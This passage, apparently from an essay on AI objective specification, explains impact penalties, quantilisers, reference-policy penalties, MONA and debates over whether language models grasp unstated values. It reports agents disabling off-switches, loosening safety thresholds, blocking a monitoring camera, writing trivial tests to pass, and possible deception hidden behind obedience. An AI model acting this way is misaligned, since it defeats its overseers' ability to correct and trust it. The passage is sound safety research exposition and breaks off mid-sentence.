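Suppose a room has five possible states, and breaking a vase puts two of them permanently out of reach. If travel time doesn't count, d is 2/5. With β at 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 10 × 0.4, or 4 points, so a robot goes around the vase if walking through it would save only 1 point. A robot that earns 50 points for an omelette would still break eggs, even if that also put two states out of reach. Earlier methods measured only whether a system could return to the baseline, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

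### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation measures how an action changes a system's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the system a set of auxiliary rewards alongside its main reward R. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total the system could still earn if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the new objective is

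R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up the changes in what the system could achieve. The denominator puts them on a common scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to move a crate that blocks its path. It can push the crate into a corner, where the robot can never retrieve it, or take a slightly longer route and push the crate sideways. The table shows how much the robot could still earn from three auxiliary rewards after each action.

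| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Push into the corner | Push sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate by the door | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Robot at the far wall | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Crate in the corner | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Pushing the crate into the corner changes the three values by 3, 0 and 1, a total of 4 out of 10. Pushing it sideways changes them by a total of 1 out of 10. With λ at 0.67, the penalties are about 0.27 and 0.07. If the shorter route earns 1 and the longer one 0.9, subtracting the penalties leaves 0.73 and 0.83, so the robot pushes the crate sideways.

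Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards contained no information about what the designer wanted. The method still avoided side effects with as few as five of them, probably because some actions interfere with almost any goal. Breaking a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to manufacture every kind of widget, including the kind the designer should have asked for.

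### What the system compares itself with

A penalty on change needs a baseline, and the obvious choices lead to odd behaviour. If the baseline is the state of the world when the system started, the system has an incentive to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. With this baseline, agents took the dish off the belt whether the penalty was based on relative reachability or attainable utility.

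A designer can instead compare the world with how it would look if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the system has no reason to interfere. But suppose its task is to rescue a vase about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the system had never acted, so each moment it stays intact counts as a deviation. Some agents collected the reward for rescuing the vase, then put it back on the belt to break.

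Attainable utility preservation uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the system gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose a robot will shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and one auxiliary reward gives it a point for each step it stays on. With the paper's discount of 0.4% per step, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The measured change is only 1 point, even though disabling the switch prevents the shutdown. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, which leaves the robot on in one simulation and off in the other.

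They penalise gains in ability as well as losses. A robot can achieve more by staying on than by being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from avoiding shutdown. The table shows how different versions performed on five small grid worlds.

| Version | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a moving pallet pass |
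|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalises losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The full method had a perfect model of its surroundings, and a version that learned without one disabled the off-switch. In a real building or company, a system would have to estimate what happens when it does nothing, and doing nothing is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the crash is the baseline, spilling coffee over the seats counts as a very small effect. The car needs a baseline such as "follow the road", but designers would have to choose a different one for each task. Several years later, Naiff and Goel (2023)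 still called a formal definition of low impact elusive in *Low-impact agency*.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the task, so the robot can no longer earn any of its auxiliary rewards. Finishing therefore brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ. When λ is 0.67, the net reward is 0.33, but when λ is above 1, the robot never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system does something useful.

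In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty automatically while the system runs. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, α. After each action, the penalty's weight, λ, changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and an action without a violation lowers it by 0.01, so one violation in ten actions leaves λ unchanged overall.

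The penalty works much as in attainable utility preservation, but scores from other AI models replace the auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati tested it on a text adventure game in which a player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Without a penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5%, and the agent earned an average reward of 54. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward 39.5, only slightly more than the 35 earned by always taking the safest action.

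These results give designers something clearer to choose than an abstract λ, but the method relies on someone noticing violations. If nobody counts loosening a safety threshold as a violation, loosening one will not raise λ. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since even one violation may be unacceptable.

### Sampling from trusted actions

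Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers, which don't need a measure of change. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, gives the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would take whichever action it expected to earn most. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that competent people make. It ranks these by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction q.

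The trusted distribution gives each action a a probability γ(a). The quantiliser rules out everything below the cut-off, so the remaining probabilities add up to q, and it divides by q to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, where c is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

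Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01 and the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.0001, the limit is 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01.

For example, suppose taxi drivers have recorded 10,000 trips to the airport. On the fastest trip, the driver drove recklessly and killed someone, which counts as a harm of 1. The other trips did no harm, so a trip chosen at random has an expected harm of 0.0001. A system that chose the fastest recorded trip would copy the fatal one every time. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 would choose at random from the fastest 100, so its expected harm would be 0.01, which is the limit. If the fatal trip had not been among the fastest 100, the expected harm would be zero.

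The designer doesn't need to know what c measures. The bound holds for deaths, noise, and any attribute the designer forgot, as long as the people who supplied the trusted actions rarely caused that kind of harm. A developer can get the same guarantee by drawing 100 answers from a trusted model and using the one that scores best. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so its chance of being chosen is at most 100 times its probability under the trusted model.

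The guarantee weakens when a system makes many decisions. Over 1,000 airport trips, the drivers would cause an expected 0.1 deaths, while the quantiliser's bound is 10. The guarantee is weaker still if one trip involves ten separate choices and the system picks from the best 1% each time, because the probability of a particular sequence of choices could rise by a factor of 100¹⁰. Quantilising over complete trips keeps the factor at 100, but requires a trusted distribution of complete trips.

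Designers must also know that the trusted distribution is safe enough. Even 30,000 trips without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate was below about 1 in 10,000. If q is 0.01, the bound then allows up to one death per 100 trips, which no taxi company would accept. A larger q gives a stricter bound but makes the chosen trips closer to average.

### Staying close to a reference policy

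A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Developers who train language models with rewards often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before that stage of training. Marklund and colleagues write a version of this as choosing the probabilities P that maximise

b × (average proxy score) − KL(P‖P₀)

P₀ is the reference policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much P differs from P₀. The number b represents optimisation pressure. The best P is each option's reference probability multiplied by exp(b × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

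Suppose the agent for the electricity grid can leave the code alone, repair faulty sensors or loosen the safety thresholds. These actions have proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3, but true values of 0, 2 and −50.

| Pressure b | Leaves the code alone | Repairs sensors | Loosens thresholds | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 54.2% | 44.6% | 1.2% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 80.7% | 6.0% | −1.37 |
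| 5 | 0.0% | 40.2% | 59.7% | −29.06 |

A little optimisation pressure helps because the agent mostly shifts from doing nothing to repairing sensors. With more pressure, it chooses the dangerous option often enough that the harm outweighs the benefit of the repairs. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising some objective at some level of pressure is better than not optimising at all. But the grid agent's designers would see only the proxy score, which rises with each increase in pressure in the table.

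*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) offers a guarantee based on how well the proxy works under the reference policy. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward there, and let g be the new policy's gain in proxy score. With gains in both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ r·g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)

χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, under the reference policy, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is how often the new policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action, divided by how often the reference policy does. The first term of the bound is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second term allows for everything the proxy misses, in case the new policy has moved entirely in a harmful direction.

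The formula also applies to a quantiliser. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a normal distribution. Choosing from the best half of the trusted actions gives a χ² of 1 and raises the average proxy score by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the true reward rises by at least 0.04. Choosing from the best 1% raises the average proxy score by about 2.67, but χ² is now 99, and the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 3.8. If r were 0.99, choosing from the best 1% would guarantee a true gain of about 1.2. A better proxy therefore lets designers use more optimisation pressure safely, which is a reason to write a fuller objective as well as limit the system.

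The usual penalty for language models compares the probability of each next action, but one small change can lead to a completely different situation. If a car takes one unusual turning and then drives normally, only one decision has changed, but every street it visits afterwards may be new. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In their experiments, which included simulated traffic control and training a language model on human judgements, this prevented reward hacking better than comparing action probabilities alone.

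Designers still have to estimate r without knowing the true reward. If they rely on human raters who overlook the same attribute that the proxy omits, the guarantee will be too high.

### Approving each step in advance

A harmful plan can consist of steps that each look ordinary. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, January 2025) describes a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, meant to stop systems from learning such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step for the rewards that follow it, including those from tricks nobody foresaw. MONA credits a step only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

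Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a point if the program passes. Its programs pass strict tests half the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training gives an average credit of 0.5 for writing strict tests and 1 for writing trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Now suppose an overseer reads the tests before the model writes the program, and rates strict tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2. Under MONA, these ratings determine the credit for writing the tests, so the model learns to write strict ones.

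Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. The first was an experiment of this kind with language models. In the second, a model processed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training could teach it to pass hidden information from one step to the next. In the third, a robot in a grid world could earn extra reward by blocking a camera that monitored its deliveries. MONA prevented these multi-step tricks even though the overseer could not detect them. But the tasks were small, and two of the three had only two steps.

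MONA does not stop a model from learning a trick that works in a single step. If trivial tests look impressive to the overseer, the model will learn to write them. MONA can also stop a model from learning useful strategies that the overseer does not understand. A chess coach who does not understand a sacrifice will give it a low rating, and a system trained on those ratings will not learn it, even if the sacrifice would have won the game.

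### What the limits cost

Critics of impact penalties object that people often want an AI system to change things. A cure for a common disease would affect hospitals, pensions and millions of families' plans, so a penalty on change would count heavily against it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference, as attainable utility preservation does, can impede desirable changes more than penalising only losses. Designers who want systems to accept shutdown therefore get less useful work from them.

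Armstrong and Levinstein reply that people can often describe the good effect they want much more clearly than all the bad effects they fear. They suggest deliberate loopholes that allow a specific large impact while the penalty still covers everything else. This works well if the effect is narrow, such as removing one patient's tumour. But a patient who recovers goes back to work, spends money and perhaps has children. The loophole has to cover these consequences too, or the penalty gives the system a reason to prevent them. A loophole wide enough to cover them might also allow harms nobody thought of.

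Turner and colleagues defend caution as part of a process in which designers watch the system, correct its objective and let it try again. A factory robot that does too little wastes some time, but one that breaks expensive equipment does damage that correcting its objective cannot undo. This is a strong argument for a tight limit early on, when the objective is most likely to be wrong. It is weaker for a system whose mistakes take years to appear, because the designers would have to keep the limit tight for years or loosen it without knowing whether the objective was right.

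Quantilisers and reference policies also find fewer new answers. If the trusted distribution includes a brilliant plan with a probability of one in a million, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 will choose it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. If the distribution does not include the plan, the quantiliser will never choose it. Marklund and colleagues agree that limiting a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and suggest that designers keep updating the objective as the system works instead of fixing it at the start.

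Defenders can also suggest widening the trusted distribution, for instance by adding proposals from many experts or from a model that generates unusual ideas. The bound still holds, but it is now a multiple of the wider distribution's expected harm, and nobody has years of experience with unusual ideas to show that this harm is low. Keeping to the original distribution hardly matters for airport trips, because the fastest 1% of ordinary trips are probably about as fast as anyone needs. A drug company looking for a new antibiotic would lose much more, since the compound it needs may be unlike anything its chemists would have tried.

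## Relying on the system to understand what was not said

Some researchers want designers to rely on AI systems to understand unstated limits, as employers rely on skilled staff. A company that hires a chemist to look for new antibiotics wants her to try things that nobody has tried. It does not restrict her to experiments her colleagues have already run or give her a list of everything she must avoid. Her manager expects her to know that she should not test compounds on her coworkers or pour solvents down the sink.

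The argument for relying on the system is that people already delegate most work through incomplete instructions, usually with acceptable results. Alice forgot to mention lava to her robot, but anyone she hired would have known to avoid it. A system that also knows how people live would not have to assume that whatever the designer left out has no value. It could also do unfamiliar things without a tight limit on how far it departs from past practice.

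### The mover and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make this case through contract law. Economists' ideal agreement between an employer and a worker is a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete reward. Yet people sign incomplete contracts every day. Suppose an employer hires a person to do the job of the robot that knocked over a vase while moving boxes. He pays her a fixed sum for each box and says nothing about vases, but she still walks around a vase in her path.

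She does so because the written terms are only part of her contract. Courts and custom add implied terms, which bind both sides although neither stated them. If she breaks the vase, her employer may dock her pay, fire her or damage her reputation, and she may feel ashamed. She can predict all this before she starts work, as well as which demands nobody would uphold, such as a demand that she finish the job after her employer has locked her out.

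The implied terms change with the circumstances. Nobody will care about the vase if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, but the patients will care a great deal if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a system that can predict whether the people around it would judge an action wrongful, and that counts that against the action. They do not propose loading a community's norms into the system, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

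Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.1 points for the time it takes to go around the vase. Its designers add a penalty of 50 points multiplied by the probability that people would judge an action wrongful. In an ordinary office, that probability might be 95% for breaking the vase, so the penalty is 47.5 points and the robot goes around. If trauma patients are waiting, the robot might lose 5 points for the delay, and the probability might fall to 1%. The penalty is then only 0.5 points, so the robot goes straight through.

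The designers had to choose the 50-point penalty for a wrongful action, even though they didn't mention vases or hospitals. With that penalty, an action with a 10% chance of being wrongful has an expected penalty of 5 points, so the robot would give up five boxes to avoid it. With a penalty of 500 points, it would give up fifty. A system can learn which attributes matter by predicting what people would condemn, but someone still has to decide how much useful work it should give up to avoid a small risk of doing wrong.

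### What carries over to machines

The analogy holds well for the causes of incompleteness. It also holds for the main part of the remedy, since laws and customs exist before anyone writes an objective, and a system can learn about them as a new employee does. It holds less well for the reasons anyone obeys those laws and customs.

Employers and workers bargain over terms, and each may hide information from the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not picture machines bargaining over their rewards, so explanations of incomplete contracts that rely on bargaining do not transfer easily to AI. Workers also arrive with interests of their own, while an AI system gets its goals from its designer. The system and the designer can still be in conflict, because if the reward differs from what the designer wants, the system can earn more reward by acting against the designer's wishes.

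The mover's good behaviour depends partly on other people, who can fine her, fire her or refuse to work with her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that these penalties seem difficult to apply to AI, so they look instead to the penalties people impose on themselves. Adam Smith described the ability to see one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator", and psychologists have found that very young children criticise someone who breaks the rules of a game the children have only just learned. A designer could try to build something similar by making predicted disapproval count as a loss. The designer would then be relying mostly on training, whereas an employer who relies on a worker's conscience can also go to court.

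Workers who cannot tell what an agreement requires can ask. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a powerful system's readiness to ask could also indicate how close its aims are to the designer's. A system with similar aims loses little when the designer overrules it, so it has less reason to avoid asking. However, counting its questions could mislead designers, because a capable system could consult people often about matters on which it already agrees with them and act without asking on the rest. Designers would also have to examine which questions it asks.

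### The norms of a role

Unstated expectations depend on the job. A locksmith may take apart the lock on a client's front door, but a babysitter may not. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should follow the standards appropriate to their social roles. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

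Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the assumption that an aligned system is one that satisfies people's preferences. They argue that preferences change over time and from one context to another, so a general-purpose assistant that aimed to satisfy them would have no stable target. Behaviour is also an ambiguous guide to what people want. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd theory that people are trying to get as little as possible of what they want. They would use rewards learned from human judgements only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

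Role norms are a good source of unstated constraints, but they give little information about personal trade-offs. Without being asked, a good letting agent tells the flat-hunter that a flat is above a bar, does not tell the landlord what she earns, and does not forge a reference to secure the lease. The duty to mention the bar helps her even though she had forgotten that she cared about noise. But the agent cannot work out from his role how much rent 20 minutes of her time is worth, so he still needs her weights.

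Existing norms may also favour the people who wrote them. A custom among letting agents could suit agents and landlords better than tenants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a role to negotiate its standards, and they expect different systems to follow different standards. This is fairer than copying a profession's current norms, but the negotiators can forget things just as the MBA students did. Letting agents can learn from a long history of complaints and lawsuits, but an assistant that negotiates for thousands of tenants at once, some of whom want the same flat, would be in a role with no such history.

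### Reading instructions as a judge reads the law

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares applying these norms to a particular case with a judge's work. A judge finds a pattern in statutes and past decisions and extends it to a new case, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Past decisions rarely settle everything, and when several extensions fit them equally well, the judge chooses by considering justice or policy. Caputo regards alignment as the attempt to give a model a similar basis for choosing, so that its answer depends on values such as fairness as well as on what is most probable.

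Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear old files from her laptop. In the past she was glad when it deleted old installers and upset when it deleted her only copy of a receipt she needed for her taxes. Two rules fit these reactions: keep whatever the law requires her to keep, or keep whatever she cannot replace. The rules conflict over a folder of holiday photographs, which she cannot replace but has no legal duty to keep. Her past reactions don't show which rule to follow, but an assistant that considered why she was upset about the receipt would probably keep the photographs.

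Caputo pairs two theories of law with two ways of training models. Ronald Dworkin held that judges should look for the principles behind the law, which resembles training a model on written principles. Cass Sunstein describes legal reasoning as analogy from case to case, which resembles giving a model a set of decided cases. Either method might protect the photographs, the first through a principle about irreplaceable things and the second through their likeness to the receipt.

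Interpreting an instruction is harder when the person who gave it had no intention about the case at hand. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people who make rules for the future are limited by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Both limits apply to the flat-hunter and the room above her office. She did not know that the room existed, and she has never decided how she feels about living there. An agent who took it for her, however wisely, would be making the decision for her rather than interpreting what she meant.

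Courts also have safeguards that an AI agent may lack. A judge usually rules after the event, hears both sides and gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. An agent interprets its instructions while it carries them out, perhaps with nobody watching, and some readings may make its own task easier. These differences are a reason to have agents record how they read their instructions and to let users challenge that reading before the agent does anything irreversible.

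### Giving reasons as well as rules

AI companies now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits several Claude models among its authors.

When it announced the document, Anthropic said that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. To use good judgement in new situations, they have to be able "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Suppose a developer tells an agent never to delete a user's files without permission. An agent that knew only the rule might replace a file's contents with a blank page, since that doesn't delete the file. If it also knew that the rule exists because people can lose years of work, it would have a reason to leave the contents alone. The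 explanation covers many actions the developer would never think to forbid.

Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model more predictable, more transparent and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" on high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in. It does not intend the rest of its guidance to work as "a rigid legal document". This resembles the proposal to rank some constraints above ordinary preferences, with judgement in place of a weighted sum.

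An agent's judgement is hard to check. A tester can count how often an agent deletes files without permission, but needs many varied cases to find out whether it understands why that matters. Only behavioural tests can show whether agents keep to unstated limits.

### A device that grants wishes literally

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, imagines a person in a wheelchair watching a building burn with their mother inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until it gets a suitable outcome. The device does not understand English, so the person shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

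The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids futures in which anyone presses that button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them.

If an outcome would normally occur with probability P, and the device resets time after that outcome with probability r, the outcome's new probability is proportional to P(1 − r). In the example below, a reset becomes less likely the farther the mother is from the building.

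| Outcome | Normal probability | Chance of a reset | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 79.9% | 99.9999% | Less than 1% |
| Firefighters carry her out | 20% | 99.99% | 17% |
| An explosion throws her far away | 0.1% | 90% | 83% |

The explosion was initially 200 times less likely than a rescue, but it scores so much better on distance that it becomes the most likely outcome. Forbidding explosions does not solve the problem, because in the essay the mother then falls from a window and breaks her neck.

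Yudkowsky then lists other things the user cares about. The mother should be healthy as well as alive, and a calm walk out with a firefighter is better than a terrifying rescue. Losing the family dog to save her would be acceptable, but saving both would be better. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A device would be safe only if it shared all its user's standards of judgement, and then the user would not need to make a wish.

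That conclusion could almost be an argument for relying on a system's understanding. The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it lacks the mover's common sense, and people have since built systems that can discuss burning buildings sensibly.

### Can a language model supply the missing values?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made part of the problem look easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. He cited GPT-4, then a leading model, which generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

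Barnett distinguished understanding what people value from being able to specify it. A system might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Designers need a function they can consult that rates how good a described outcome is. He expected models would soon be able to do this about as well as an average person. Getting a system to care about these ratings is a separate problem, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

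Barnett also argues that MIRI's researchers had expected specification itself to be hard. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

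In 2024, Yudkowsky answered critics who had read his essay as a prediction that AI would misunderstand people. He said that even in 2007 he would have expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to know that people want their relatives out of burning buildings alive. That is why the story is about an Outcome Pump rather than an AI that keeps making bad guesses about people. He distinguishes a system's beliefs from its preferences, which determine what it tries to bring about. A system can predict what someone would say about a rescue using only its beliefs, but it can carry out the rescue as they would wish only if its preferences contain the same information.

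He says the essay is about how much information the preferences must contain. He uses 13,333 bits, or the answers to that many yes-or-no questions, as a stand-in for a number he cannot estimate precisely. In the essay, he takes no position on how hard it is to give a system those preferences. A letting agent could pass a written test on exactly what his client wants, however long the test, and still send her to the flat that earns him the highest commission.

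### Where they disagree

Barnett and Yudkowsky agree that a sufficiently capable system would know what people value, and neither takes a model's good answers about values as proof that the model cares about those values. They disagree about how much the answers achieve. Barnett thinks a model that can openly rate outcomes gives designers a usable statement of the whole wish, which the Outcome Pump's user lacked. Designers would still have to make a system pursue that statement, which he counts as a separate task. Yudkowsky regards the answers as more evidence about what a model believes, and thinks people are mistaken to conclude from them that anyone can easily get the same information into a superintelligence's preferences.

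Barnett and Yudkowsky also disagree about what MIRI argued in the past. Barnett says its researchers described both specifying values and making an AI care about them as hard. Yudkowsky says his larger argument was about making an AI care. The quotations from Soares support Barnett on what MIRI said about specification, but even if he is right about that, it doesn't follow that current methods can make a powerful system care about those values.

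Other critics in the same discussion object that Yudkowsky's distinction understates what models do, because models trained to follow instructions largely carry out what people mean rather than just predicting it. One critic asked whether Yudkowsky's view would still hold if a model matched the top 1% of people on long computer tasks, followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down. This is a reasonable challenge, because anyone proposing a theory about superintelligence needs to explain what evidence weaker systems could provide. But a system might obey because it cares about people or because it is deceiving them, and its behavior would look the same in both cases for as long as deception served its goals.

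Another participant points out that models came to understand people before they became dangerously powerful. Developers can therefore use that understanding in training to help systems fill gaps in their objectives, while they are still able to correct mistakes. They would probably not have had this option if understanding had arrived only with superintelligence. But understanding does not guarantee success even on small matters. When users asked for a poem without rhymes, models of that period tended to write one that rhymed, although they may well have known the difference.

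Barnett's function would also be a proxy objective. He considers it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement from it than people have, which seems right for an adviser. But if another system searched millions of plans for the one the function rated highest, it would favour plans that the function wrongly rated highly.

### Common sense under a strong reward

A reward can also lead people to act against their common sense, even when they know what good work is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' work on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of what matters. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. If a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to mislead customers about what their cars need. A fixed salary can serve the school better because it doesn't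 encourage teachers to focus on the part of the job that is easy to measure.

Designers can apply this by rewarding measurable results less strongly than they could. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest this for a self-driving car's speed, because the car also has to cooperate with other drivers and designers have no reliable way to reward that. They also suggest rewarding systems for the wider results of their work. A system that labels photographs on a social network could be rewarded or penalized according to the network's size, advertising revenue and publicity. When Google's software labelled black people as gorillas, the error probably hurt the company on all these measures. Such measures can reflect harms that nobody listed, but only after the harm has happened, and only if the people affected can influence the company's results.

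A coding model that is rewarded when its program passes the tests is in much the same position as the teacher. It may have learned that the user wants a program that works, but training rewards it for passing the tests. A weaker reward for passing would let the model rely more on what it has learned about the user, but it would perform worse wherever the tests were a good guide.

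## How much damage an omitted variable does

How strongly to reward the measurable part of a job depends on how badly the rest could suffer. Some omissions do little damage. A letting agent who doesn't know that a flat-hunter likes blue front doors will probably still find her a good flat. But if an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software ignores the risk of a blackout, people could die. Two papers use mathematical models to examine why some omissions do more damage than others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study attributes that compete for limited resources, and Marklund and colleagues calculate how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable system to make it safe.

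### A recommender that drains what it does not measure

In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute that people care about. U(s) is what the state is worth to them, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ. The designer's proxy objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The system changes the world in small steps until the proxy score is as high as the limit allows.

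In the recommender example, the true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Because the attributes are squared, each extra point uses more of the 100 units than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

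Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. This state uses the whole budget and is worth 16. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. The table shows what happens if the system raises revenue and engagement equally, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
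|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers want, and at (5, 5, 5, 5) it reaches the best state the budget allows. It keeps going because the proxy score is still rising. By (7, 7, 1, 1) it has undone all the improvement it made. The last step adds about 0.14 to the proxy score and lowers diversity and well-being by a combined two points.

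The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the value that people would gain if the system spent one more unit of the budget on it. In the example, it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so people gain when the system moves resources from well-being to revenue. When every attribute is at 5, all the sensitivities are 0.1 and no move helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity is 0.07 for revenue and 0.5 for well-being, but the system is still moving resources to revenue.

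### Two theorems

Theorem 1 concerns where the omitted attributes end up. If the state settles at a final point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This proves that a system that has maximized its proxy has pushed every omitted attribute to its floor, however much people valued those attributes.

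Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad. A smaller example shows why. Suppose only revenue r and well-being w matter, they share a budget of r + w ≤ 4, and the true value is 4√r + w. The system starts at r = 1 and w = 3, where the true value is 7. Its proxy is revenue alone, so its final state depends on how far well-being can fall.

| Floor for well-being | Final revenue | Final true value |
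|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| −5 | 9 | 7 |
| −12 | 16 | 4 |
| −21 | 25 | −1 |
| −96 | 100 | −56 |

If the floor is zero, the system drives well-being to its minimum and still reaches the best possible state. If the floor is −5, people end up where they began. If the floor is lower still, they end up worse off, and their loss grows without limit as the floor drops.

Theorem 2 makes this general. Call a problem u-costly if fully optimising the proxy leaves people with a true value of u or less. The theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u:

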